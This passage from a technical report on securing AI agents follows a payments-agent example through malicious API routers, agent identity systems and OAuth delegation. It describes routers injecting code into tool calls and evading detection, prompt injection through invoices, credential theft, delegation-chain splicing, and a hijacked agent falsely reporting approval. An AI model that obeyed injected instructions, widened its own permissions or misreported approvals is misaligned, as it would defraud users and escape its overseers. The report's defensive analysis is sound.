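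In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often routers abuse this position. The team, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and several partners, bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also planted credentials that would alert them to any use.

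Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the tool calls. Seventeen free routers led to the use of planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one drained a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Two of the nine hid their behaviour. One waited for 50 requests before attacking. The other attacked only agents that were working on Rust or Go projects and ran commands without asking for approval.

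Nine of the 428 routers were bad, or about 2%. That rate doesn't apply to gateways in general, because the sample came from the cheap end of the market, mostly Chinese-language marketplaces, and excluded corporate deployments. The true rate within that market is probably higher, since other routers may misbehave only under conditions that the tests never met. Only one of the 28 paid routers was bad, which is too few to tell whether paying makes a customer safer. Most of the free routers ran on two open-source templates. One of them, New API, has 1.25 million downloads according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), so the market is not small.

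An honest router can also put its customers at risk, because it may pass their requests to another router they don't know about. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, and other operators' traffic soon flowed through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without approval, so an attacker controlling the decoys could have run code on the users' machines.

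The team also used synthetic attacks to test defences that a customer can install. A filter that allowed downloads only from approved sites and packages blocked every basic attack and 1% of harmless commands. The filter failed every time the attacker hosted the malicious code on an approved site. Software that looked for unusual tool calls caught 89% of plain injections but only about half of the evasive ones. Neither defence would help much with the payments agent, where the attacker only has to change an account number.

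Providers could address tampering more completely by signing each reply, so that the application can detect any change before it acts. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that does this for tool calls, and signing would not stop a router from reading secrets. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) addresses both tampering and the reading of secrets by running the router inside a protected area of the processor. The operator can't inspect this area, and customers get cryptographic proof of the program running there. The prototype blocked all four kinds of attack in the paper's tests, but customers have to trust the hardware instead of the operator.

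The simplest protection is to connect directly to the provider. A company that runs its own gateway avoids unknown operators but has to do their work itself. Crosley describes a LiteLLM flaw, made public in August 2026, that let any logged-in user redirect a request so that the gateway sent its provider keys to a destination the user chose. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but companies that run LiteLLM still have to install the fix.

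### NIST's Cyber AI Profile and control overlays

NIST is writing two sets of guidance that would cover these stages, and neither is finished. The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. Of its three focus areas, only securing AI system components concerns AI system security. The other two are using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft sets priorities among security outcomes and leaves the detailed controls to the second project.

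That project produces control overlays, which select and adapt controls for a particular use from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for any computer system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, one each for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The components to protect include training data and model weights. The title dates from 20 October 2026, after an executive order made "super intelligence" the official term.

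Both projects appear to be behind schedule. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a NIST manager in May expected the next draft of the profile and the predictive AI overlay in the summer, and the agent overlay by early autumn. NIST planned to finalise the guidance by 2027. But NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the profile's new name, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The overlays page, last updated on 20 October, has only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. For now, a company that wants controls for an agent has to choose its own from the general catalogue.

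### An intact model with tools

Suppose the payments company's provider trained the model on clean data and guarded the weights, the company's libraries are genuine, and there is no router between the company and the provider. The agent can still copy a fraudster's account number from an invoice into a draft payment.

Kim and colleagues list six ways to attack agents, and only one, model poisoning, alters the model. The others work through what the agent reads, remembers or calls, including the descriptions of its tools. In the paper's account, a simple chatbot has only two targets, its input and the model's parameters, but each tool or data source that a company connects adds another. For example, an attacker who steals an agent's OAuth access to a mailbox can use the mailbox without attacking the model.

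The payment system receives only a well-formed request with a valid key. The model's signature can't be used to determine which agent sent the request or on whose authority.

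## Agent identity: what is being identified and how it is proved

Suppose the payments company runs two copies of its agent, with the same model and instructions, and one of them drafts a payment to a fraudster. Whether "the same agent" also drafted yesterday's correct payments depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who suspects the model wants to find every program that uses it. An administrator who wants to stop the faulty copy has to find one running process, and an auditor wants to know whom that copy was acting for.

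For an employee, the answers to these questions all refer to the same person, but an agent has no body to connect them. Anyone with the files can copy its model, its developer can rewrite its instructions, and it may remember nothing from one run to the next.

### Four layers of identity

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, separate four layers that people tend to run together.

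| Layer | What it identifies | Artefact | Lifetime | In the payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their origin | Model card, fingerprint of the weights | Until the developer retrains the model | The rented language model |
| Configured agent | A model set up for a job, with instructions and tools | Agent card, fingerprint of the instructions | A session or task | The invoice-matching instructions and the three tools |
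| Running workload | One process on one machine | Short-lived certificate or signed token | Brief, and renewable | The process now working through the mailbox |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed | OAuth token | As long as the grant lasts | The accounts manager's consent to read mail |

A model card is a developer's description of a model's training data, intended use and test results. It does not prove that the model now running is the one described. An agent card is a file that lists an agent's name, address and skills for other agents to read.

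The lifetime in the second row looks too short for many business agents. The payments agent might keep the same instructions for months and reset only its working context between tasks. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that delegated authority differs in kind from the other three, because a model, an agent or a workload can each carry it.

### Copies, new instructions, swapped models and sub-agents

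At the end of the month, the company might start a thousand copies of the agent to clear a backlog. There would then be one model, one configured agent and a thousand workloads. If all the copies read the mailbox through the accounts manager's consent, there would be only one grant.

The distinction matters when several agents must approve an action, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend for actions of moderate stakes. Two copies of the payments agent with separate certificates would satisfy a rule that requires approval from two workloads, but an invoice that fools one copy will probably fool the other. It would be better to require approval from two different configured agents, and better still to require that they also use different models.

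Suppose a developer adds a line to the instructions telling the agent to trust any supplier with five years of history. The model, the process and the manager's consent stay the same, but the agent will treat some invoices differently. A fingerprint of the instructions would reveal the change. But if access depended on that fingerprint, even correcting a typo would require a new approval. A workable compromise is to review changes to instructions the way engineers review changes to code. Microsoft recommends keeping agent configurations in version control, as with code.

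Replacing an agent's model may completely change how it behaves, even though its instructions stay the same. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity record, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Even if the payments company's provider supplied that fingerprint, each routine model update would halt the invoice queue. Recording the model's version and retesting the agent when it changes would provide most of the same protection.

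The payments agent might also start a sub-agent to check a delivery. The sub-agent is a new configured agent because it has its own instructions, but it may run in the same process as its parent. A system that identifies processes would then identify the two agents as one workload. To limit the sub-agent separately, the company has to run it in its own process or give it a narrower token.

The configured agent is usually the right unit to grant access to, because its instructions and tools determine which rights it needs. The credential, however, has to go to the running workload, because that is what can present it.

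### Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to save a key in a file that its process can read. Any other program that reads the file can pose as the agent. Encrypting the file doesn't solve this, because the process then needs another key to open it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, gets round the problem by relying on facts about the process that others can check. SPIRE is software that implements the standard, with a central server and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's developers call the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the procedure. For a payments agent on a machine rented from Amazon, it runs as follows:

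1. An administrator registers the name "payments-agent" on the server, along with the properties that a process must have to receive it. These could include the system account it runs under.
2. The helper proves which machine it is on. It obtains an identity document from Amazon and sends it to the server, which checks it with Amazon and issues the helper a certificate of its own.
3. The helper collects the registrations that apply to its machine, asks the server to sign a certificate for each, and stores the results.
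4. The payments agent's process asks the helper for its identity, without presenting a password or key. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
5. If the properties match the registration, the helper hands over the certificate, a private key that belongs to it, and the root certificates for checking other programs.
6. The process connects to the order database. Each side presents its certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key and checks the other's certificate. Engineers call this mutual TLS.
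7. The helper obtains a new certificate before the old one expires, and the cycle continues without anyone having to replace a key by hand.

The checks on the machine and the process are called attestation. Certificates last one hour by default, according to CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, and a stolen key is useless once its certificate expires. An hour is still long enough for a thief to create draft payments, but a key stored in a file might work for years.

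The company now has to trust Amazon's records and the machine's operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system can make another process look like the payments agent. SPIRE limits the damage somewhat, because its server sends each helper only the registrations meant for that helper's machine.

Workload identity can tell thousands of copies of an agent apart, as Otsuka and colleagues say, but SPIRE does this only if the administrator registers properties that differ between the copies. Copies with identical properties match the same registration, and those on the same machine receive the same stored certificate. A company that wants to be able to stop one copy out of a thousand therefore has to plan for that when it registers them.

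Mutual TLS also covers only one connection at a time. If a gateway sits between the agent and the database, the database authenticates the gateway, not the agent. SPIFFE offers signed tokens for such cases but advises using certificates where possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can reuse it. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would have the agent sign each request with a private key, so that a stolen token alone would be useless. Otsuka and colleagues found that the draft's security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

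### A hijacked agent with a valid certificate

Suppose the payments agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions and starts collecting confidential mail. It's still the same process, running under the same system account on the same machine, so SPIRE keeps renewing the agent's certificate every hour, and the order database correctly identifies the caller as the registered payments agent.

Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container of an identity and not its content. Hardware that proves which program is running doesn't help either, because prompt injection leaves the program unmodified and changes only the text the model reads.

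They suggest connecting behaviour monitoring to the credential system, so that an agent's credentials are revoked when it shows signs of hijacking. Short-lived certificates suit this well. Once somebody notices the odd mail searches, the administrator can remove the agent's registration, and its access expires within the hour even if no service checks for revoked certificates. But a person or a monitoring system has to notice the hijacking first, because the certificate doesn't show it.

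The same paper also proposes redefining identity as a continuous comparison between what an agent declares and what it does, expressed as a confidence score. This seems to put too much into one concept. The payment system has to accept or refuse each request, so somebody would still have to choose a cut-off. A fraudulent payment that resembles an ordinary one would barely lower the score. It's clearer to use identity to establish which agent is calling and other controls to judge the action.

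The paper's broader claim, that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles, also fits poorly with its own findings. The only standard it rates as ready for production is workload identity, which engineers developed for ordinary programs, and it cites the payments company Block as already using SPIFFE in production. The claim is better supported for chains of several agents, for which the paper found no production-ready standard.

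### Stolen keys, impostors and forgotten agents

Most identity failures have simpler causes than a hijacked model. Anyone who copies a static key can use it until someone replaces it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that monitoring tools, which look for unusual behaviour, may also miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's credentials.

In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google created so that agents can contact one another, agents write their own agent cards. An impostor can therefore publish a card for a "purchasing agent" and offer to confirm orders without stealing anything. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even if the impostor signs the card, no third party vouches for its contents.

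Forgotten agents that keep their access are a more mundane problem. For example, an engineer builds a second payments agent for a trial, then the trial ends and the engineer leaves. The agent's key still gives it access to the payment system, and nobody is monitoring the agent.

A registry that lists every agent with its owner, roles and credentials makes it easier to keep track of each agent's separate identity. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to compare the registry regularly with the agents actually running, and to refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. The comparison can reveal unregistered agents and entries for agents that no longer run.

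Otsuka and colleagues argue that if a company strictly refuses unregistered agents, employees whose useful agents stop working will move them to places where the company can't see them at all. This is a good reason to make registration quick, but it hardly justifies letting unknown programs into the payment system.

A named owner gives the security team someone to contact about an agent. Microsoft recommends that the owner confirm every 6 to 12 months that the agent is still needed, and that administrators search every quarter for agents without an owner. If nobody confirms, Microsoft advises evaluating the agent for removal, so it keeps its access in the meantime. With an expiry date, the forgotten trial agent would lose its access automatically. However, a useful agent will occasionally stop working because its owner went on holiday before renewing it.

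### Where the figures on shared keys come from

Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. Both figures come from a 2026 survey published by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. Otsuka and colleagues don't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The 45.6% is close to the Cloud Security Alliance's 43% for shared service accounts, which also came from a vendor-backed survey. Sharing credentials is evidently common, but neither survey reliably measures how common.

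The same paper cites a ratio of 144 non-human identities to each human one. The figure comes from a report on the first half of 2025 by Entro Security Labs, which analysed 27 million non-human identities and is part of a company that sells protection for them. An analysis of real accounts is better evidence than survey answers, but the companies in it may not be typical. The ratio also covers all kinds of non-human identities and doesn't show how many belong to AI agents, so Otsuka and colleagues go too far when they use it to estimate the burden of verifying agents.

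Silverfort, an identity security company, counted agent identities more directly in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*. Slightly more than half of the customer Microsoft directories it examined contained agent identities, and almost half of those directories had over 100. Silverfort's customers have already bought identity protection, so they may be further along in adopting agent identities than other companies.

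### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Those agent identities belong to Entra Agent ID, an extension of Entra ID, the service in which many companies keep their employees' accounts. Each organisation has its own separate directory in Entra, called a tenant. Microsoft builds agents' identities from four kinds of object:

- A blueprint is the template for one kind of agent. It holds the credentials and the shared settings.
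- A blueprint principal represents the blueprint within a particular tenant, and the logs record it as the creator of agents there.
- An agent identity is the account of a single agent, with its own identifier and permissions.
- An agent's user account is an optional extra for systems that accept only users. An agent that needs its own mailbox would have one.

Microsoft also distinguishes two human roles. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose, and the owner handles its technical administration. Owners can manage credentials and appoint other owners, so an attacker who takes over an owner's account can do the same.

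If the payments company ran ten agents from one blueprint, each would have its own agent identity. An agent identity has no credentials of its own, so the agent's software first uses the blueprint's credential to get a token for one named agent identity. It then exchanges that token for a second one that a service such as the mail system accepts. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about where the credentials are held. Its page on blueprints mentions separate credentials for each agent, but outside researchers confirm that only the blueprint has them.

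This arrangement concentrates risk. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent created from it, and a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant. An ordinary Entra application has only one identity per tenant. If many customers install a software vendor's blueprint, a break-in at the vendor can reach all of those customers' agents. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) gives a similar warning.

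Giving ten agents their own identities under one blueprint therefore solves only part of the shared-key problem. Each token identifies a single agent, so the company can tell which one acted and disable only that agent. But a thief with the blueprint's credential can still pose as any of the ten.

The design still has security benefits. Datadog Security Labs acknowledge that it stops attackers from planting credentials on individual agent identities, and it gives administrators one place to guard. In an emergency, they can disable the blueprint to prevent all its agents from authenticating. Microsoft recommends using managed identities, whose credentials are handled by its cloud service, so there is no stored secret to steal. The risk then depends largely on who can change each blueprint and which agents a company puts under it; a payments agent, for example, shouldn't share a blueprint with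 an agent that schedules meetings.

An administrator can grant certain permissions once on the blueprint principal, and every agent identity created from that blueprint inherits them. Datadog Security Labs found that these inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identities. An auditor who inspects only the payments agent's account could therefore underestimate what it can do.

Microsoft blocks agents from the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, and from permissions such as full control over all user accounts. Its authorization guide states that agents can receive only lower-privileged roles, but the guide's list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator. The block therefore protects the directory better than it protects the business data outside it. For example, the payments agent needs to read only one person's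 mail, but it could be given a role that administers the whole company's mail system.

The people who manage agents also need limits. Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role was supposed to cover only agent-related objects, but Silverfort discovered that someone with this role could also take control of program accounts unrelated to agents, some of which had much greater privileges. This was probably because Microsoft had built agent identities on an existing type of program account and had not restricted the new role to agent accounts. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on 9 April.

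Entra is also becoming a registry for agents that run elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that agents on platforms from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others would receive Entra identities, and that the rollout was due to finish in December. Microsoft says organisations have registered over 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for managing them. This shows how quickly organisations are registering agents, but a registered agent may be idle, and registration alone doesn't prove that anyone has limited its rights.

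### Decentralised identifiers

An Entra agent identity can obtain tokens only in the tenant that created it. If a supplier's agent contacts the payments agent about an overdue invoice, the payments company's registry has no entry for it. A decentralised identifier (DID) is meant for such cases. The holder generates a key pair and publishes an identifier linked to the public key, often on a blockchain. Anyone can check the holder's signatures without a central login service. An issuer can add a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about the holder, for example that this agent handles billing for a certain supplier.

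*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. A controller, here the supplier, generates the agent's keys and registers its DID on a blockchain. An issuer checks claims about the agent and signs them. When the two agents meet, the payments agent sends a new random number, and the supplier's agent signs that number together with its credential, so an eavesdropper can't reuse an old reply. The supplier's agent must also give evidence of its current state, such as its context and workload. SPIRE doesn't check what an agent is doing.

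The paper argues against central registries because agents appear on demand, move between platforms and interact in such numbers that a central login service becomes a bottleneck. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, AgentDID took seconds to run and its blockchain fees stayed below one US dollar. That would be acceptable for a first contact between two companies but slow for an agent that calls dozens of tools per invoice.

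Deciding whom to believe is harder. Xu and colleagues assume that the controller and the issuer behave correctly, and a fraudster posing as a supplier would violate that assumption. The fraudster can create a valid DID and sign everything correctly. To reject the fraudster, the payments company needs a list of issuers that it trusts to vouch for real suppliers, and somebody has to maintain that list and withdraw bad credentials. Otsuka and colleagues similarly conclude that governance of decentralised identifiers remains centralised.

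Inside one company, a central registry is the better choice, because the company already decides which agents may exist and wants to be able to shut them off itself. DIDs are more useful between companies that don't share a login service, provided both accept the same issuers. Even then, a credential showing that an agent belongs to the supplier doesn't prove that anyone at the supplier authorised it to change the bank details.

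## Delegation: how an agent acts for a person

An agent's certificate identifies the program calling the payment system. The system also needs information about whose work the agent is doing and what that person allowed, which delegation is supposed to supply. OAuth handles delegation well when one person authorises one agent. When agents pass work to other agents, OAuth can still record who took part, but a service at the end of the chain can't verify that record or the limits that applied along the way.

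### Impersonation and delegation

The easiest way to let the payments agent act for the accounts manager is to give it the manager's login. The payment system then treats every request as the manager's own. *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this impersonation. Within the rights it receives, the agent is indistinguishable from the manager. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the payment system can see that it is acting for the manager.

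Suppose the manager may both draft and release payments. If the agent impersonates the manager, the payment system can't let the manager release payments while refusing the agent. If the agent pays a fraudster, the log records the payment under the manager's name, and the manager has little evidence that the agent made it. Under delegation, the company can set a rule that agents never release payments, whatever rights the person they act for has.

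A service account has the opposite fault, because the log shows the agent but not the person. This is fine for a nightly backup that no particular person requested. But if three managers share the payments agent, the order database can't limit each request to what the requesting manager may see.

Companies still use impersonation, partly because many older systems accept only human users. Jones and colleagues note that the login service can restrict an impersonating token to certain actions, a short period or a single use. This reduces the damage an agent can do, but the payment system will still record the action under the wrong party's name.

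### Exchanging a token for the payments agent

Suppose the company wants every draft payment to show both the manager and the agent, so it stops using a service account for the payment system. The manager logs in and starts the morning run, which gives the agent a first token for reading orders and creating drafts. The agent's software then exchanges this token for a narrower one:

1. It sends the first token to the company's authorization server as the subject token, which represents the person it is acting for.
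2. It adds an actor token, which represents the agent. The agent's workload identity can supply this.
3. It names the payment system as the service it wants to call and asks for permission to create drafts.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy on whether this agent may act for this manager.
5. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the payment system.

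The server signs the new token. Decoded, its contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "accounts-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "payments-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "drafts:create",
  "exp": 1796378700
}
```

The first field names the issuer, here the company's authorization server. The payment system uses the others to decide whether to accept the request.

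| Field | Meaning here | Question for the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The accounts manager, for whom the agent acts | May this manager create drafts? |
| `act` (actor) | The payments agent, which makes the request | May this agent do so for the manager? |
| `aud` (audience) | The payment system | Does the token name this service? |
| `scope` | Creating draft payments | Does it cover the requested action? |
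| `exp` (expiry) | 10:05 UTC on 4 December 2026, in seconds since 1970 | Has the token expired? |

If the agent tries to release a payment with this token, the payment system rejects the request, even though the manager could release the payment. If the agent sends the token to the order database, the database rejects it because the token was issued for a different audience.

An agent that requests access to several services at once can easily get more access than it needs. Under the standard, a token grants every one of its scopes at every one of its target services. Suppose an agent needs to read orders in the order database and create drafts in the payment system. If it requests one token with "read" and "create" for both services, the token also lets it create orders. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

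The standard makes the actor token optional and lets the authorization server decide whether the new token names an actor. A company can therefore follow the standard and still end up with impersonation. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), records both parties differently, with the person in the subject field and the agent in `client_id`, the field for the OAuth client. This works with the ordinary consent procedure, so the token for the manager's mailbox may already show both. However, `client_id` holds only one name, so it can't list a chain of agents.

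The token above works for any draft until it expires. When a service has several internal components, Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging this token for a transaction token, which covers one transaction with fixed details such as the amount. A thief who found the transaction token for the €4,200 invoice in a log could not use it to draft a larger payment.

The draft also covers approval in the middle of a task. If the agent's own window asks the manager to confirm a payment, clicking there does not authorize it. The agent has to obtain a matching grant from the authorization server, for example after the server sends a notification to the manager's phone. Otherwise a faulty or hijacked agent could falsely report that the manager had agreed. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the existing protocol for such notifications doesn't fit mid-task approvals well, so this part needs more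 design work.

### A sub-agent and shrinking scope

Suppose the payments agent asks a delivery agent to check whether some goods arrived. It passes on a token that only allows reading orders. The delivery agent exchanges this for a token of its own, using its own credential as the actor token:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "accounts-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery-agent",
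    "act": { "sub": "payments-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "order-database",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796378640
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the request, and the inner one names the agent that passed on the work. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors are "informational only" under the exchange standard. The order database should therefore base its decision on the manager and the delivery agent, and ignore the payments agent.

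Each agent in a chain should receive no more rights than the one before it. If S₀ is the set of the manager's rights, S₁ the payments agent's and S₂ the delivery agent's, the rule is S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀. In the example:

- S₀ = {read orders, create drafts, release payments}
- S₁ = {read orders, create drafts}
- S₂ = {read orders}

Giving the delivery agent the right to release payments would break the rule because the payments agent doesn't have that right, even though the manager does. Without the rule, the payments agent could bypass its own limits by starting a sub-agent with wider permissions. A sub-agent's access should also expire no later than its parent's.

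The rule allows S₂ to equal S₁, so it stops rights from growing but doesn't ensure that a sub-agent gets only what its task needs. Checking the rule can also be harder than comparing two lists. One service's "finance:all" may include another's "orders:read", although the names have nothing in common. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, observe that narrowing requires an agreed ordering of scopes, which differs between fields.

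### Where token exchange falls short

OAuth doesn't let a refreshed token gain scope, but token exchange has no such rule. Jones and colleagues mention a narrower token as one possible result and leave the policy to each deployment. An authorization server can compare the old and new scopes and refuse any increase. Without that check, it could give the delivery agent the right to edit orders and still comply with the standard.

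Even if every server follows the rule, the order database can't confirm that they do. The token contains the delivery agent's scope but not the payments agent's, so the database can't compare the two. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the `act` field identifies each actor but leaves out the limits applied at each step. The authorization server also writes the field without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the work.

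This makes it possible to forge a chain from genuine parts. In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya sent the IETF's OAuth working group an analysis titled *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. In the payments company, suppose the accounts manager uses the payments agent and the treasurer uses a separate treasury agent. An attacker who controls the payments agent finds the treasury agent's credential in a shared log and has the payments agent present it with the manager's token. Each is valid on its own, and the standard doesn't require the server to check whether they belong together. The server then issues a properly signed token that names the treasury agent as acting for the accounts manager, although it has never done so.

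Chhaya rates this as critical for systems that use the chain in access decisions or audits. The rating seems too high for access decisions, because the standard already tells services not to rely on earlier actors and the attacker needs a valid token for the manager. In one version of the attack, the second agent willingly hands over its credential. Both agents then did take part, and the failure is that the server let an unsuitable agent act for the manager. The danger to audits is real, though, because if the attacker stole the credential, an investigator would blame the treasury agent for something it never did.

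The standard offers a partial remedy, an optional `may_act` field that lists who may act for the subject. If the manager's token named only the payments agent and the delivery agent, the server could refuse the treasury agent's credential. Chhaya acknowledges that this doesn't help if a listed agent is compromised. A company can also keep its own record of every exchange and check chains against it.

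Withdrawing a delegation is also unreliable. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An authorization server may pass revocations down the chain, but it isn't required to. If the manager withdraws consent at 10:01, the delivery agent's token may keep working until it expires at 10:04. The standard also allows the server to issue a refresh token, which could extend access well beyond that.

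### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Most agents use these standards through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The 28 July 2026 revision of its *Authorization* specification applies selected OAuth features to connections over the web. The agent's software acts as the OAuth client, and the MCP server acts as the resource server. If the client sends a request without a token, the MCP server rejects it and returns the information needed to find the right authorization server.

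When a client requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. This prevents one server from reusing a token at another. Suppose the payments agent connects to an outside tool for reading invoices. A dishonest operator of that tool could try the agent's token on the company's order database, which would reject it because the token's audience is the invoice tool. MCP servers also must not pass a client's token on to the services behind them. If the invoice tool needs to call a translation service, it must get a separate token. All this depends on each server checking the audience, and a stolen token still works at the server it was meant for.

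The client must also check which authorization server has answered it. This defends against a mix-up attack, which becomes possible when one client deals with several authorization servers:

1. The payments agent's client starts a login with a dishonest authorization server.
2. That server redirects the manager's browser to the company's real one, where the manager agrees to the access.
3. The real server sends a one-time code back to the client.
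4. The client still believes it is dealing with the dishonest server and sends it the code, which the attacker can try to exchange for a token.

Under the July revision, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. It then compares the issuer in the response with the recorded one, character by character. In the attack above the two differ, so the client does not send the code. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their issuer in the response. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client continues without the check. According to the specification, a future revision is expected to make including the issuer mandatory.

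Client ID metadata documents let an authorization server identify a client that hasn't registered with it in advance. The server needs to know the client's name and the addresses to which it may send codes, but registering every client with every server beforehand is unworkable when agents find new tools as they go. Instead, the client publishes its details at a web address, which also serves as its identifier, and the server fetches them when needed. The older alternative, in which clients register themselves automatically, is now deprecated. A published document shows that whoever controls the website vouches for the details, but that person could be a fraudster.

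Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension, spares employees from approving each connection. It uses an identity assertion grant, which Kasselman and colleagues describe in a draft. The accounts manager logs in with the company's identity provider, which manages employees' logins. The agent's client presents proof of that login and receives a signed grant for a specific authorization server. It then exchanges the grant there for an access token, without asking the manager to log in again.

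This arrangement lets a company administrator, instead of each employee, decide which tools employees' agents may use. It works only if the tool's authorization server trusts the company's identity provider. The administrator could also approve too much access for the whole company at once.

The shrinking rule applies from one agent to the next, but MCP allows a single agent's scope to grow over time. If the payments agent lacks a permission in the middle of a task, the server can return the name of the missing permission. The client then requests a token that combines the new permission with those it requested before. The authorization server must still approve the request, but the procedure does not remove permissions the agent no longer needs. After a long task, the agent may therefore hold far more permissions than its next step requires.

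In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements in the July revision and finds that none introduces a fundamentally new authorization concept. Issuer checks, for example, come from an existing OAuth standard. Companies with experienced identity teams should therefore find most of the specification familiar.

The specification makes authorization optional, so an MCP server can comply without checking tokens. Tools that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate through standard input and output take credentials from their environment instead. The specification doesn't cover how the authorization server works internally, including how it decides who gets access to what. It also covers only the step from a client to one server. If that server is an agent that passes work to others, the company needs token exchange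 or something similar for the later steps.

### Proposals for longer chains

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, has made the most progress towards becoming a standard. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. The draft combines existing standards and deliberately defines no new protocols. To access a resource under another company's authorization server, the agent exchanges its token for a grant and presents that grant to the other server. The draft therefore inherits the weaknesses of token exchange.

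Other drafts would change the token itself. Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose a structured field for the delegation chain. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve and check the chain across exchanges, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Full disclosure would help an auditor, but it would also show a supplier which agents the payments company runs internally. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would give the `act` field the same structure in different kinds of token. In *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), Carleton, who works at Anthropic, adapts the framework of Kasselman and colleagues to platforms that host many agents for each customer. These drafts are proposals by individuals, and each lapses after six months unless its authors renew it.

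#### Relational authorization

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, keep delegation in a central database instead of a token. The database records relations such as "the accounts manager delegates to the payments agent". When an agent requests a document, the system grants access only if three conditions hold:

- Some person has permission to see the document.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
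- The agent has an active session in an area of work that includes the document.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their model grants an agent access only when all three conditions hold. If the manager withdraws the delegation, access ends at the next check unless another chain supports it. This avoids the problem of old tokens if every request goes through the central system.

However, the proof doesn't establish the shrinking rule, because it compares each agent's access with a person's rights, not with those of the agent before it. In the notation above, it keeps S₂ within S₀ but not necessarily within S₁. If the delivery agent had a session in a wider area than the payments agent, it could read documents that the payments agent couldn't. The theorem also requires only that some person in the database could have authorised the access. An agent that works for two managers could therefore use one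 manager's permission while doing the other's work, unless the company adds a check.

The delegation rules slow access checks modestly. Ibrahim and Li added them to two synthetic access models, one resembling Google Drive and the other Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, and in the largest Drive case it took 1.3 times as long as it did without the rules. The mean rose to 2.2 times the baseline, so a minority of checks became much slower. The tests ran on a single computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and real companies' delegation chains may be less regular than the generated ones.

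#### Revoking one delegation among several

Suppose a purchasing agent also delegates work to the delivery agent. If the company withdraws only the payments agent's delegation, the delivery agent should keep working for the purchasing agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat this as a question about a graph G, in which each delegation is an arrow e from one agent to another. The agents that should lose their authority are

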